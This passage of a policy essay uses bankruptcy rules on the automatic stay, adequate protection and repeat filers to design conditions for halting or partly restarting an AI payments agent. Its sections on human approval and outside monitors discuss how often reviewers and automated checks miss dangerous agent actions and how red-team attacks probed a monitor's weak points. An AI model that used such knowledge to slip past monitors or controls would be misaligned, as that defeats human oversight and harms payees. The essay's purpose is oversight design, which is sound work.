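An official could let the payments agent make some payments, under conditions, while the review continues, instead of keeping it off or restarting it in full. Bankruptcy judges have a similar option. They can leave the stay in place on condition that the debtor gives the creditor adequate protection, and § 361 of the Bankruptcy Code lists the forms this can take.

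### What adequate protection pays for

Suppose a bankrupt company owes a lender $100,000, and the lender has a lien on a machine worth exactly that. The company needs the machine, which loses $2,000 of its value each month. After ten months of the stay the machine is worth $80,000, and the lender is $20,000 short. The text of § 361 in the U.S. Code's *Title 11* offers three ways to close the gap:

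- cash payments, here $2,000 a month;
- an additional or replacement lien, perhaps on a truck worth $20,000;
- other relief that gives the lender the "indubitable equivalent" of its interest in the machine.

The third phrase comes from Judge Learned Hand, who wrote that a creditor worried about his principal "wishes to get his money or at least the property". Any substitute had to compensate him completely. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Adequate Protection* describes the phrase as a flexible catch-all. For example, when a borrower in the army had to move to Germany with his car, a court found the lender protected because the soldier's insurance would apply there. But in *Order Requiring Periodic Payments as Condition for Continuation of Automatic Stay*, a creditor relied on a passage from Hand saying that a promise to pay is not enough.

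*Riva Equipment Corp. v. Wheeler (In Re Wheeler)* (Glennon, 1981) concerned a log skidder that a bankrupt logger used to haul timber. The debt on it was about $48,700, and it was worth $49,000. The skidder was losing $744 in value a month, so the $300 difference would have lasted less than two weeks. The judge accepted the logger's offer of $1,200 a month, together with insurance on the skidder, as sufficient protection for the creditor.

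A lender with a larger margin may need no payments. The American Bankruptcy Institute reports that courts often accept a margin above 20% of the property's value as enough protection and often reject one below 11%. The bank in the warehouse example has a margin of exactly 20%, so a leaking roof could lower the warehouse's value enough that the company has to start paying.

### No payment for waiting

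In *Timbers*, the company that owned a Houston apartment project owed its lender $4.37 million, and the project was worth at most $4.25 million. The project's value was rising slightly, so there was no decline to compensate the lender for. The lender wanted payment for the delay in foreclosing, and the bankruptcy judge ordered the company to pay 12% annual interest on $4.25 million, or $42,500 a month. The U.S. Department of Justice supported the lender in its *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Petitioner*.

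In 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously ruled against the lender, holding that the "interest in property" a debtor must protect is the value of the lien and does not include a right to foreclose immediately. Another provision of the Code allows a secured creditor to collect interest on its claim during the case only if the collateral is worth more than the debt, and only out of the surplus. The Court thought it unlikely that Congress had meant to give lenders without a surplus the same interest through the adequate protection rule. If the case drags on, those lenders can get the stay lifted unless the debtor shows a reasonable possibility of reorganizing successfully within a reasonable time.

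### When the protection falls short

When the protection a court orders turns out to be too little, section 507(b) of the Bankruptcy Code gives the creditor's claim for the shortfall priority over the other expenses of running the bankruptcy.

*In re Moulton Excavating*, a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Utah, shows how much this can be worth. The Internal Revenue Service let a bankrupt company spend cash that secured the company's tax debt, in return for a replacement lien and a promise of at least $25,000 a month. The company fell $200,000 behind, the equivalent of eight monthly payments, and its liquidation left about $290,000. The court put the IRS first in line for its $200,000, which left about $90,000 for everyone else.

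This priority is worth nothing if the money has run out or the creditor cannot prove a loss. After Sears went bankrupt, some of its lenders claimed that their collateral had fallen in value during the case. The courts found that it hadn't, so the lenders got nothing under § 507(b), according to Justia's *In re Sears Holdings Corp* (2022). *The Government As Secured Creditor*, an archived U.S. Department of Justice manual for government lawyers, states that a creditor must also have asked for protection earlier in the case.

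### Protecting outsiders instead

In bankruptcy, adequate protection compensates the party that the stay restrains. The same rule for AI suspensions would compensate the operator for the halt, but compensation is mainly an issue for wrongful halts. If the agent resumes during the review, the greater need is to protect outsiders in case the report is true.

Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code is a closer model for this. It covers a debtor that wants to use property on which a creditor has a lien. In the American Bankruptcy Institute's example, a shirt maker wants to spend the proceeds of shirts that secure a bank loan. It needs the bank's consent or the court's approval, and it has to prove that the bank is adequately protected. The operator of the payments agent is in much the same position, because it wants to keep using something that may cost other people money.

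The operator should also propose the conditions, since it knows which ones it can carry out. In the bankruptcy case *American Security Bank, N. A. v. Robson (In Re Robson)* (Watson, 1981), a bank asked the court for adequate protection, and the judge answered that the debtor had to propose it and the court would only decide whether it was adequate.

Two parts of the bankruptcy rules would work badly here. One is that creditors have to ask for protection. Most of the payees won't know they can, so the official should require it even if no one asks. The other is the *Timbers* rule, which depends on how the Code divides limited money among creditors. A supplier that gets its $500 back two weeks late may have paid bank charges in the meantime, and an operator that wants to restart early can reasonably be made to cover them.

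### Human approval

The obvious condition is that a person must approve each payment before it goes out. Approval could prevent almost any kind of harm if the person noticed the errors, but recent evidence suggests people often miss them.

The largest test is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the permission requests, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

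Anthropic was arguing that this automated check should be the default, and the testers were not risking their own projects. Still, other research supports the same conclusion. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review had contributed to the harm in 105. In 80 cases the user had approved everything in advance, and in 31 the request did not make clear what the command would do.

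In Anthropic's test, adding human review to the automated check would have raised the share of commands caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught just six commands that the check missed.

People review AI systems better when they have fewer, larger decisions to make. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of requests for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it shows them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer.

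The number of staff needed to check the payments agent's work leads to the same conclusion. If it takes three minutes to compare a payment with its invoice, checking 20,000 payments a day takes 1,000 hours, or 125 full-time employees. Checking only the 2,000 payments to new accounts takes 13 employees. If the fault affects only new accounts, those 13 people see every wrong payment.

Reviewers still have to notice what is wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident but missed hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of what was wrong. Reviewers of payments should therefore see the invoice and the supplier's registered account number alongside the button. The paper also cites two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the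 same reliability, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, so it is hard to predict how many reviewers an agent will need.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long reliance on automation may also weaken the skills reviewers need. They recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognize fatigue. An official could check whether this works by adding a few deliberately wrong payments each day, which the bank knows not to send, and could withdraw the system's permission to run if the reviewers approve too many.

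### Caps, earlier versions and outside monitors

A spending cap limits the loss whatever its cause, and the bank can enforce it without knowing anything about AI. The cap should apply to each payment, each payee's total and the day's total. It is hard to say how often such caps hold in practice, so the official should ask the bank to show that it rejects a test payment over the limit.

The main weakness of a cap is that a payment's size is a poor indicator of its importance. Employees would still have to enter urgent payments above the limit by hand.

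Restoring an earlier version of the agent helps if a recent update introduced the fault. But *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that consequences outside the system may remain unrepaired, and that a mistake the system has saved may still affect its later work. Restoring last month's version of the payments agent would not bring back the missing money, and the operator would also have to restore the agent's saved copy of the supplier list.

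An outside monitor limits how long a fault can run. The best available evidence is from Anthropic's automated check, although it is the developer's own and deals with computer commands. It caught 89% of dangerous actions, and this rate did not fall as sessions got longer, which is an advantage over people. Separately, the safety company Apollo Research designed attacks to find the check's weak points. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. These attacks were meant to be difficult, so neither figure estimates the miss rate in ordinary use. A monitor that misses 7% or 11% of dangerous actions is not enough where one mistake would be intolerable.

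The payments agent's monitor compares account numbers with the supplier list, which is easier than judging commands. During the review, the bank or another outsider should run that monitor so that the operator can't loosen its checks.

### Insurance and money in escrow

Insurance can repay the victim of a wrong payment when the operator has no money, though it doesn't prevent the payment. Bankruptcy courts have disagreed about how far to trust a third party's promise to pay. The American Bankruptcy Institute describes one court that accepted federal insurance on a mortgage as adequate protection, and another that thought an unsecured guarantee offered a lender "little or no protection". A policy can also lapse, which the Justice Department's manual gives as a possible reason to lift the stay. An AI operator's insurer might dispute the claim or rely on an exclusion for software errors. The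 official should read the policy before the agent restarts, and the insurer should have to notify the official before canceling it.

Money in escrow is more dependable because a neutral party already holds it and pays it out on agreed terms. In a bankruptcy case, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2010) approved releasing escrowed adequate protection payments to junior lenders. If the excavating company in Utah had deposited its eight payments in advance, the IRS would not have had to compete for what was left.

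An escrow account leaves victims uncompensated if it is too small or if they never claim from it. Someone missing $20 may not bother to file a claim. If only a tenth of the affected payees asked for their money, the rest would bear the loss even if the account held enough to repay everyone. The monitor or the bank should therefore identify wrong payments every day, and the escrow holder should refund the victims without waiting for a claim.

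### Two weeks of small payments

Suppose the review will take 14 days, and the official allows the agent to make only payments under $50. The agent makes 6,000 of these a day, averaging $20 each, or $120,000 a day. At a 4% error rate, $4,800 a day is at risk. A deposit of 14 × $4,800, or $67,200, would cover that risk for the whole review.

Without the cap, the operator would have to deposit $5.6 million, which few start-ups could afford. The table compares possible losses under several conditions. The second row assumes people catch wrong payments as rarely as Anthropic's testers caught dangerous commands, which is probably too pessimistic. The last row assumes the supplier list is correct.

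| Condition | Payments a day | Loss over 14 days at a 4% error rate | Loss in one day if every payment goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | $5.6 million | $10 million |
| A person approves each payment and catches 13.6% of errors | 20,000 | $4.8 million | $8.6 million |
| Only payments under $50 | 6,000 | $67,200 | $120,000 |
| Only payments under $50, and a monitor stops the agent after four mismatches | 6,000 until it stops | About $80 | About $80 |

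The deposit will fall short if the error rate is higher than estimated. If the fault spread to every payment, $67,200 would be gone in less than 14 hours. Covering that for two weeks would take $1.68 million, but a smaller deposit is enough if someone checks the payments every day and can stop the agent. A deposit of $182,400 covers 13 days at the 4% rate and one day on which every payment goes astray.

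The monitor makes the cap much more useful. At a 4% error rate, a faulty agent makes its fourth mistake after about 100 payments, or 24 minutes, and the monitor stops it after a loss of about $80. If the agent runs for days without being stopped, that is good evidence that it can handle small payments. A full halt would prevent anyone from collecting this evidence. The same run is weaker evidence about large payments, because the fault might affect only those.

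Whether two weeks of small payments are worth the risk depends on what users need. The agent would make 30% of its usual payments but move only 1.2% of the money. If the $60,000 daily cost of a halt depends on the number of payments, the small ones save users $18,000 a day. That exceeds the $4,800 at risk, so they are worth making even if the report is certainly true. If the cost depends on the amount of money, they save only $720 a day, and without a deposit they are worth making only if the report has less than a 15% chance of being true.

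A deposit also makes the operator bear the loss. An operator that knows its agent is faulty has little reason to put up $67,200 to keep it running, so its willingness to pay is some evidence that the agent works. But a rich operator might pay anyway to keep its customers, so the official shouldn't treat the offer as proof.

A legislature could follow § 507(b) and rank the payees ahead of the operator's other creditors if the deposit runs out. But only Congress could make that ranking binding in bankruptcy, and halting the system promptly when the deposit runs low would be simpler.

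### Harm that no deposit can cover

Adequate protection is based on the assumption that everything it protects has a price. According to the Justice Department's manual, a creditor is entitled to the benefit of its bargain in value, not in kind. This is fair to a lender, who wanted money in the first place, but no sum in escrow can replace a person's life, make a secret confidential again, or remove an image that thousands of strangers have copied.

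Suppose a different report alleges that one in 1,000 of the agent's confirmation emails contains another customer's bank details. If the agent sends one email for each payment, the $50 cap still allows six leaks a day, because an email about a $20 payment can reveal as much as one about a $20,000 payment. If a monitor caught 89% of the leaks, about nine would still get through in two weeks. The deposit could refund misdirected payments that the monitor missed, but it could only pay damages after a leak.

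The better condition is to turn off the agent's emails. The agent could keep making payments while employees sent confirmations from a fixed template. This is the least risky kind of conditional relief for an irreversible harm, provided the operator can separate the function that might cause the harm from the rest of the system.

Sometimes conditions can't fully protect the people at risk, and the official must then either refuse to let the system run or accept tight limits. There are good reasons to refuse. Limits make the harm less frequent but no less serious, and even a good monitor misses some cases. The people at risk have not agreed to the conditions, while the operator gets the revenue. If the reported incident involves the agent evading its controls, conditions that depend on those controls offer little protection.

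But a flat refusal can also lead to deaths, for example if a clinic can't pay for its dialysis supplies. If an official could only halt everything or restart everything, they might then restart everything, which would be worse than letting a few payments through.

A sensible rule would refuse conditional relief by default when the alleged harm is one that money can't repair, except for work whose interruption threatens the same kind of harm. For that work, the agent could prepare each payment, and a person could check it against the invoice and send it. At three minutes per payment, one employee can check 160 in an eight-hour day, so the official could set the daily limit at 160 payments per trained reviewer. The permission should expire after a day unless the official renews it, so that an emergency arrangement doesn't become the normal way of running a suspended system.

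## Limits on repeat and bad-faith filers

After an operator gets its agent running again, another report can suspend it the next day. Bankruptcy courts have faced a similar problem in foreclosures. A homeowner could file a petition the day before a sale, let the case fail, and file again the day before the next sale, getting a new stay each time. Congress has passed several limits on this practice, most of them in 2005.

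### How the stay weakens with each filing

Tony Washington filed for bankruptcy six times starting in 2015, the year his mortgage company began foreclosing on his Louisiana property, and each case ended in dismissal. The Fifth Circuit's *Washington v. US Bank Natl Assoc* (2026) gives the dates of the last three.

Washington filed for bankruptcy on May 19, 2021, and the court dismissed that case on July 19. He filed again on January 5, 2022. Under § 362(c)(3), an individual who had one dismissed case pending in the previous year gets a stay that lapses after 30 days. If Washington had no others in that year, this stay would have run out on February 4. The court dismissed the second case on February 10. He filed a third time on the morning of May 19, 2022. Because he had now had two dismissed cases pending within the previous year, the new petition brought no stay under § 362(c)(4), and the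 foreclosure sale went ahead later that day.

Washington sued for $6 million. He argued that the lender should first have asked the court to confirm that there was no stay. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that a creditor may ask for such an order but doesn't have to.

A debtor can avoid both limits by showing good faith toward the creditors whom the stay would restrain. The court can then extend the stay if one earlier case was dismissed, or start a stay if two were. But the law often presumes bad faith, for example when the debtor's circumstances have not substantially changed since the last dismissal. The debtor then needs clear and convincing evidence of good faith, a higher standard than civil cases usually require.

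Another limit applies to the property rather than the person who files. A lender that wins relief under § 362(d)(4), which covers schemes to hinder creditors, can record the court's order in the land records. According to the text on GovInfo, the order then binds anyone who files a case affecting the property in the next two years. A later debtor can ask for an exception if circumstances have changed. Such an order would have suited the Long Island house in *Fraser*, where two people filed six petitions between them.

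Section 109(g) bars anyone from filing for 180 days if they drop a case after a creditor has asked for relief from the stay, or if their case is dismissed for willfully disobeying the court. *When the Automatic Stay Is Not Automatic* (Moskowitz, 2026) describes a New York debtor who dropped her case while her mortgage company's request for relief was pending. She filed again less than three months later, four days before a foreclosure sale. The mortgage company held the sale without asking the court, and in January 2026 the judge upheld the sale.

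### What the 2005 limits achieved

Repeat filing was common before the reform, especially in chapter 13, where people with regular incomes repay their debts over several years. Norberg and Velkey found that at least half the chapter 13 debtors in their sample had filed another case, according to *Cycling Through Chapter 13* (2006), a post on the bankruptcy law blog Credit Slips. Most of those other cases came within a year.

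The clearest comparison of filings before and after the 2005 law covers one district in northern Texas. Greene (2015) reports in *The Failed Reform* that two researchers compared 3,327 cases from 2004 with 2,537 from 2006. The share of repeat filers did not change, but refilings within a year fell by nearly 40%, and the average gap between cases rose from 2.2 to 3.9 years. Some debtors had apparently learned to wait a year before refiling. The comparison is rough because many people rushed to file before the law took effect in October 2005.

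Greene's own evidence suggests that the limits had little effect on debtors who refiled without waiting. In a national sample of 2007 filings, she examined people who had filed two chapter 13 cases in a row. Judges granted 98% of their requests to extend the stay, although only 19% of the requests included detailed evidence of changed circumstances and 21% included none. Creditors objected to 7% of the requests. The one judge who did not simply grant a request told the debtor to start paying the mortgage company immediately.

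The sample had only 73 cases, and the 98% can't measure deterrence, since people who expected to lose may never have filed. But most of the judges Greene interviewed thought Congress had targeted the wrong people. Debtors who gave a specific reason for their first failure mentioned lost work (40%), technical mistakes (33%) and illness (18%). Several judges saw real abuse in third and later filings, which they said were rare.

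Repeat filing remains common. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *2025 Report of Statistics*, 32% of the year's 204,165 chapter 13 petitions list another filing in the previous eight years. The courts also counted 13,508 chapter 13 cases that debtors had refiled within 180 days of a dismissal, 8% more than in 2024.

The first of these figures is probably too low because it relies on debtors to disclose their own history. Credit Slips' *Revisiting How Many People Have Filed Bankruptcy* (2024) compares two counts that cover all types of bankruptcy. On the official forms, 19% of filers since 2014 had disclosed an earlier case, while Belisa Pang estimated from credit reports that 36% were repeat filers. The two counts cover different periods, but in a spot check the post's author easily found undisclosed cases that the courts' own computer system had flagged. A regulator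 that limits repeat reports should therefore match filers' names itself instead of asking them about earlier reports.

The limits can also hurt people who aren't stalling anyone. In *In re Davon Weatherholt & Tina Weatherholt* (2026), a Michigan couple had paid into a repayment plan for years before falling behind. The court dismissed their case on March 2, 2026, and they filed again on April 13. Their lawyer prepared a request to extend the stay but did not file it until May 21, eight days after the stay had lapsed. No creditor objected, and Judge Paul Hage saw no sign of bad faith, but he held that he had no power to extend the stay. Although the rule is meant to limit repeat filing, one of the couple's few options was to drop the case, file a third one, and ask for a stay in the new case, as Hage suggested they might.

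Courts still disagree about what a second filer loses. Section 362(c)(3) ends the stay "with respect to the debtor". Most courts read this as leaving the estate's property protected, and the estate includes nearly everything a chapter 13 debtor owns. Greene found 42 decisions that read the rule this way and 13 that read it more broadly.

*Rose v. Select Portfolio Servicing, Incorporated*, a 2019 appeal, shows that the results can be odd. ShaRon Rose had filed four bankruptcy cases, three of them days before a scheduled foreclosure sale. She then argued that her repeat filings had cut her stays to a total of 135 days, so the lender's time to foreclose had run out. The court adopted the narrow reading, counted all 269 days, and ruled for the lender. In May 2025 a Wisconsin judge took the opposite view of the rule, reasoning that the narrow reading leaves secured creditors with nothing useful,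 according to the American Bankruptcy Institute (ABI). ABI's *The Automatic Termination of the Automatic Stay* reports that the Supreme Court has declined to settle the matter. An AI rule should state whether a repeat filer loses the automatic halt, the right to file, or both.

### One automatic delay for each generic drug

Drug patent lawsuits are a closer parallel to repeated reports against one AI system. A company that wants to sell a generic copy of a drug may tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the brand-name maker's patent is invalid or that the copy does not infringe it. If the brand-name maker sues within 45 days of receiving notice, the FDA cannot approve the copy for up to 30 months, unless the patent expires or a court rules for the generic company first. This delay starts without a judge first considering whether the lawsuit has merit.

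The Federal Trade Commission's July 2002 study *Generic Drug Entry Prior to Patent Expiration* found that one such delay usually did little harm. The FDA took about 25.5 months on average to approve a generic drug even when nobody sued, and district courts took about as long to decide the patent cases.

The trouble came when a brand-name maker listed another patent with the FDA after the generic company had applied, sued over that patent, and got up to 30 more months of delay. The FTC found that this happened with eight drugs between 1992 and 2000, six of them since 1998. The generic versions were delayed an extra 4 to 40 months. Courts had ruled on the later patents in four of the eight cases, and each time found the patent invalid or not infringed. Nobody checked the listings, because the FDA said it lacked the expertise and resources, and courts would not let generic companies sue over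 them.

The commission recommended one automatic delay for each generic application, covering only patents that the brand-name maker had listed before the application arrived. Congress largely adopted this in 2003 and also let a generic company, once sued, ask the court to order the removal of a wrongly listed patent. A brand-name maker can still sue over a patent listed later, but it has to persuade a judge to grant an injunction to keep the generic drug off the market during the lawsuit.

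This limit applies to each generic drug whose approval is delayed, so a brand-name maker cannot escape it by finding another patent. The AI equivalent would be one automatic halt for each system, with later reports going to an official who decides whether to order another. But an AI agent can change overnight, whereas a generic drug stays much the same after the application. A payments agent that passed review on Monday may be faulty on Thursday because of an update, so the limit would need to reset with each new version.

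### Cheap notices and machine-made reports

Brand-name drug makers had to pay for a lawsuit, but a copyright owner can get material removed from a website just by sending the platform a notice. A platform that ignores the notice risks being liable for the infringement. The sender must swear under penalty of perjury that it may act for the copyright owner, but it need only state a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful.

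Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield studied a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, mostly automated ones sent to Google's search engine, in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016). In 4.2% of the sampled requests, the material was plainly not the work the sender named. Another 28.4% raised other doubts, such as whether the use was lawful. The 4.2% alone would amount to about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set.

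The person who posted the material can reply with a counter-notice. The platform must then restore the material in 10 to 14 business days unless whoever sent the original notice goes to court. This sensibly puts the burden of suing on the person who wants the restraint, but the wait is long. Ten business days would cost the payments agent's users about $840,000. Few people seem to send counter-notices, so a low number of them is weak evidence of how many removals were right.

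The TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images and has no counter-notice process. It also protects platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith, so they have little reason to question a request. Platforms have had to comply only since May 2026, which is too recent for a dependable error rate. The short deadline is easier to justify for intimate images than for the payments agent, because a published intimate image may do lasting harm within hours, and wrongly removing an image usually harms fewer people than wrongly halting a service.

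AI makes reports even easier to file. Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. In January 2026 he ended the project's cash rewards for reporting security flaws. He wrote that the share of reports describing a real flaw had fallen from more than 15% to less than 5%, and he blamed much of the decline on people who submitted AI-written reports without checking them. For the payments agent, if none of the money is recoverable, the same fall would take halts from breaking even to costing three times what they save.

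But AI-written reports are not always bad. By spring 2026 Stenberg was describing a different problem, a flood of AI-assisted reports, many of them good. A ban on machine-made reports would have kept out the good ones too. It would also block a complaint from a supplier whose accounting software detects a missing $500 and drafts the report.

A better rule would have the office that receives a report judge it on the evidence, regardless of who or what wrote the text. An AI tool can fake an invoice or a bank statement in seconds, so the office should get the payment record directly from the bank. It should also merge reports about the same payment, or it could end up handling a single error a hundred times.

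### One filer with many reports, one system with many filers

Bankruptcy can treat all repeat filings alike because the debtor who files is normally also the person the stay protects. With AI incidents, ten failed reports from one person are a reason to doubt that person's eleventh, but ten reports about the same agent from unrelated people may mean that the agent is faulty, even if each report looked weak by itself.

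In the earlier payments example, a sound agent draws about two reports a day from payees whose account numbers somebody mistyped, and a faulty one draws about 82. If the reports are independent, a sound agent would draw ten or more in a day about once in 59 years, while a faulty agent would reach ten in about three hours. An official who rejected each report as a probable typing error would miss this pattern, so rejected reports should stay on file and count toward a total. The total that prompts a review has to rise with the number of payments an agent makes, because a busier agent will draw more reports even if it is sound.

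Reports aren't always independent. News of one fault may prompt people to blame the agent for unrelated mistakes, and a competitor could recruit ten people to complain. Counting bank-confirmed wrong payments is safer than counting complainants, since recruits can't easily produce ten real payments that went wrong.

For a single filer, the share of reports that turn out true matters more than the number that turn out false. A bank that reports 50 agents and is right about 20 is wrong about 30, but 40% of its reports are true, well above the 15% threshold. If a filer's reports stopped triggering halts after two failures, the rule would also disable the automatic monitor, the fastest filer, within about a year. When a monitor causes a wrong halt, its settings should be checked instead.

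Most people will file too few reports for the share that are true to be meaningful, so a fixed number of failures is a reasonable substitute. Suppose half of all filers are careful and 60% of their reports are true, while only 4% of reports from the other half are true. Overall, 32% are true, as in the screened group of 140. After one failed report, the chance that the filer's next one is true drops to about 20%, and after two it is about 12%. If none of the money is recoverable, the threshold is 15%, so a filer's reports should stop triggering an automatic halt after two failures. If half is recoverable, the threshold is 30%, and one failure is enough.

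These figures depend on what counts as a failure. Bankruptcy counts nearly every dismissal, so the Weatherholts fell under the same rule as people who file only to stall a sale. An AI rule should count a report as a failure only when a reviewer has examined the system and found no fault. It shouldn't count a report rejected for a missing signature, or one that led the operator to change something before the review ended.

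### Ten reports against the payments agent

Suppose one person files ten unfounded reports against the payments agent, one after another, and each report halts the agent for two days. The 20 days cost users $1.2 million. If the person's reports no longer trigger an automatic halt after the first two fail, the agent is halted for only four days, at a cost of $240,000.

The same person could get around this limit by asking nine friends to file. Each would have a clean record, so the cost would again be $1.2 million. A drafter could instead tie the limit to the allegation, so that after two failed filings nobody could halt the same version of the agent over the same kind of fault. Or the limit could cover the whole system, whatever the allegation. In the table, the single filer makes the same allegation each time.

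| Automatic halt ends after | One filer, ten reports | Ten filers, same allegation | Ten filers, ten allegations | True reports that would not halt the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | None |
| Two failures by the filer | $240,000 | $1.2 million | $1.2 million | Those from a filer who was wrong twice |
| Two failures of the allegation | $240,000 | $240,000 | $1.2 million | Those that repeat a rejected allegation |
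| Two failures against the system | $240,000 | $240,000 | $240,000 | All later ones |

The strictest limit saves the most money, but it also prevents the most people from stopping an agent by filing a report. Suppose two reports fail, the agent then develops a real fault, and the third report is true. If that report doesn't stop the agent and an official takes two days to act on it, payees lose $800,000. The limit would have saved users $960,000 if the remaining eight reports had all been false, so one true report among them cancels most of the benefit, and two would more than cancel it.

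A limit that removes only the automatic halt would avoid much of this loss. A bankruptcy court can still order a stay on request after two dismissals, and a barred filer's report could likewise go to an official who must decide within four hours. Payees would then lose about $67,000 before the agent stopped if the report were true, and users would lose nothing if it were false.

If the limit applies to the whole system, the operator could also arrange for two weak reports to fail and so protect its agent from the next one. Bankruptcy law guards against a similar trick. Section 362(n) generally denies a stay to a small business that files again within two years of an earlier case. It makes an exception when creditors file against the business without its collusion. The bar also applies to a company that buys substantially all of the business, unless the buyer proves it acted in good faith.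 An AI rule needs similar provisions for filers who set up new companies and for operators who arrange reports against themselves.

The best rule probably combines a limit on each filer with a limit on each allegation. New evidence should lift the limit on an allegation. For example, suppose an agent passes its review and then makes a wrong payment. A bank record of that payment should halt the agent again, even if the complaint is otherwise identical to two that failed.

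Ten filers with ten different allegations could still get past both limits. One answer is to narrow the halt instead of withdrawing it. After two failed halts in a month, a new report could stop only payments to accounts the agent has not paid before, which costs users $6,000 a day. The other eight reports would then cost $96,000, bringing the total for all ten to $336,000. If one of those eight were true and the fault went beyond new accounts, an official would have to extend the halt.

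## Making the halt hold, and paying for a wrongful one

Limits on repeat filing protect operators from too many halts. A legislature also has to decide what happens when an operator ignores a halt, and when users lose money because of a mistaken one. Bankruptcy law is more useful for the first problem than for the second.

### Breaking the stay

In bankruptcy, an act that breaches the stay may have no legal effect, the person it injures may recover damages, and a court may punish the offender for contempt.

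Courts disagree about the legal effect of an act that violates the stay. Some treat it as void, meaning it never counted, and others as voidable, meaning it stands until somebody gets a court to set it aside. According to ABI's *Like Willful Violations, Technical Stay Violations Are Void, Not Just Voidable*, a California judge in December 2022 took the same view as the Alabama court in *Scott*, that such acts are void even if whoever committed them did not know about the bankruptcy.

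*Violations of the Automatic Stay Void or Voidable* counts four federal appeals courts that treat acts violating the stay as void and four that treat them as voidable. It lists the Eleventh Circuit under "voidable", but that court called such acts void in a 2025 case. According to Jones Day's *First Impressions* (2025), Rajesh Patel filed for bankruptcy during an arbitration against his brother's family. He and his lawyer carried on with the arbitration and never told the arbitrator that the stay barred it. When Patel lost, he argued that the award was void. The bankruptcy court annulled the stay back to a date before the award, which let the award stand, and the Eleventh Circuit agreed that it could do so.

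Voiding every action taken in breach of a halt would work badly for the payments agent. Even if the report were true, about 19,200 of the 20,000 payments the agent made in a day during a halt would go to the right accounts. Reversing them would take money from suppliers who had earned it. A better rule would let correct payments stand and bar the operator from charging for them.

Under § 362(k), as published by GovInfo, an individual injured by a "willful violation" of the stay "shall recover" actual damages, including legal fees, and may recover punitive damages in appropriate circumstances. A creditor's violation is willful if the creditor knew about the stay and intended the act, even without intending to violate the stay.

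Partly obeying a stay is no defense either. *In the Matter of With Purpose, Incorporated* (Elrod, 2026) concerned investors in a failed start-up who dropped their claims against the company when it went bankrupt but kept trying to question its co-founder under oath. One of their claims against him belonged to the bankruptcy estate, so trying to question him breached the stay. The investors had to pay his legal fees, after the bankruptcy judge reviewed them line by line and halved them for duplicate staffing.

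### Doing nothing can be a breach

The Supreme Court has limited what counts as a breach of the stay. According to Justia's *Chicago v. Fulton* (2021), the ban on exercising control over the estate's property covers only "affirmative acts that would disturb the status quo". Chicago had impounded the debtors' cars before the debtors filed for bankruptcy, so keeping them did not disturb the status quo.

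The ruling covers one of the eight kinds of act that the stay forbids. Stites & Harbison's *Automatic Stay Does Not Mean Debtors Get Their Cars Back Automatically* notes that the Court left open whether keeping a car might break the separate bans on enforcing liens and collecting debts. ABI's *Circuit and District Court Splits on Important Bankruptcy Issues* interprets a later appeals ruling as hinting that creditors with lawsuits already under way may also have to act to stop them. ABI's *Sutton, In re* (2025) reports that a Colorado court cleared a creditor that had taken no new step after learning of the bankruptcy and had promptly asked to pause its pending contempt case.

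Copying *Fulton*'s test into an AI rule would be a serious mistake. If an agent is making 14 payments a minute when a report arrives at 9:00, those payments are the status quo, and an operator could avoid disturbing it by doing nothing while the agent carried on. The rule should therefore require the operator to stop the agent, and treat every payment after a short grace period as a breach. *Fulton* is still useful for things the operator merely keeps, such as a stored copy of the model, which harms nobody and which investigators may need.

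### How sure a court must be before it punishes

Contempt is a court's power to penalize people who disobey its orders. The leading bankruptcy case on contempt, *Taggart v. Lorenzen*, concerned a debtor's discharge from old debts rather than the stay. After the discharge, Taggart's former business partners went on to collect legal fees from him in a lawsuit that had begun before it. The bankruptcy court held them in contempt, but an appeals court excused them because they honestly believed the discharge did not cover the fees.

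In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), the Supreme Court held that a court may hold a creditor in contempt if there is "no fair ground of doubt" that the order barred what the creditor did. It rejected both a standard close to strict liability, under which any breach would be contempt, and a standard under which honest belief always excuses a breach. An unreasonable belief is usually no excuse, though good faith can reduce the penalty.

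The Minnesota State Bar Association (2019) points out that the Court did not decide whether the same standard applies to the stay. The question matters mostly when the injured party is a company, because many courts read "individual" in § 362(k) to mean a human being. In those courts, a company has to rely on contempt. ABI reports that an Ohio judge applied *Taggart* and did not hold a creditor in contempt for an action that was "ill-advised" but arguably lawful. For a human debtor, Hagan (2026), a bankruptcy judge in Tennessee, considers contempt the wrong remedy because § 362(k) already provides one.

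An AI rule could use both standards without making them depend on who was hurt. The operator would compensate anyone who lost money because the agent kept running, even if the operator had made an honest mistake. It would pay a fine only if there was no fair ground of doubt about what the halt covered. For example, an operator might reasonably wonder whether a halt on "payments to new accounts" covers payments to an old supplier that has changed banks.

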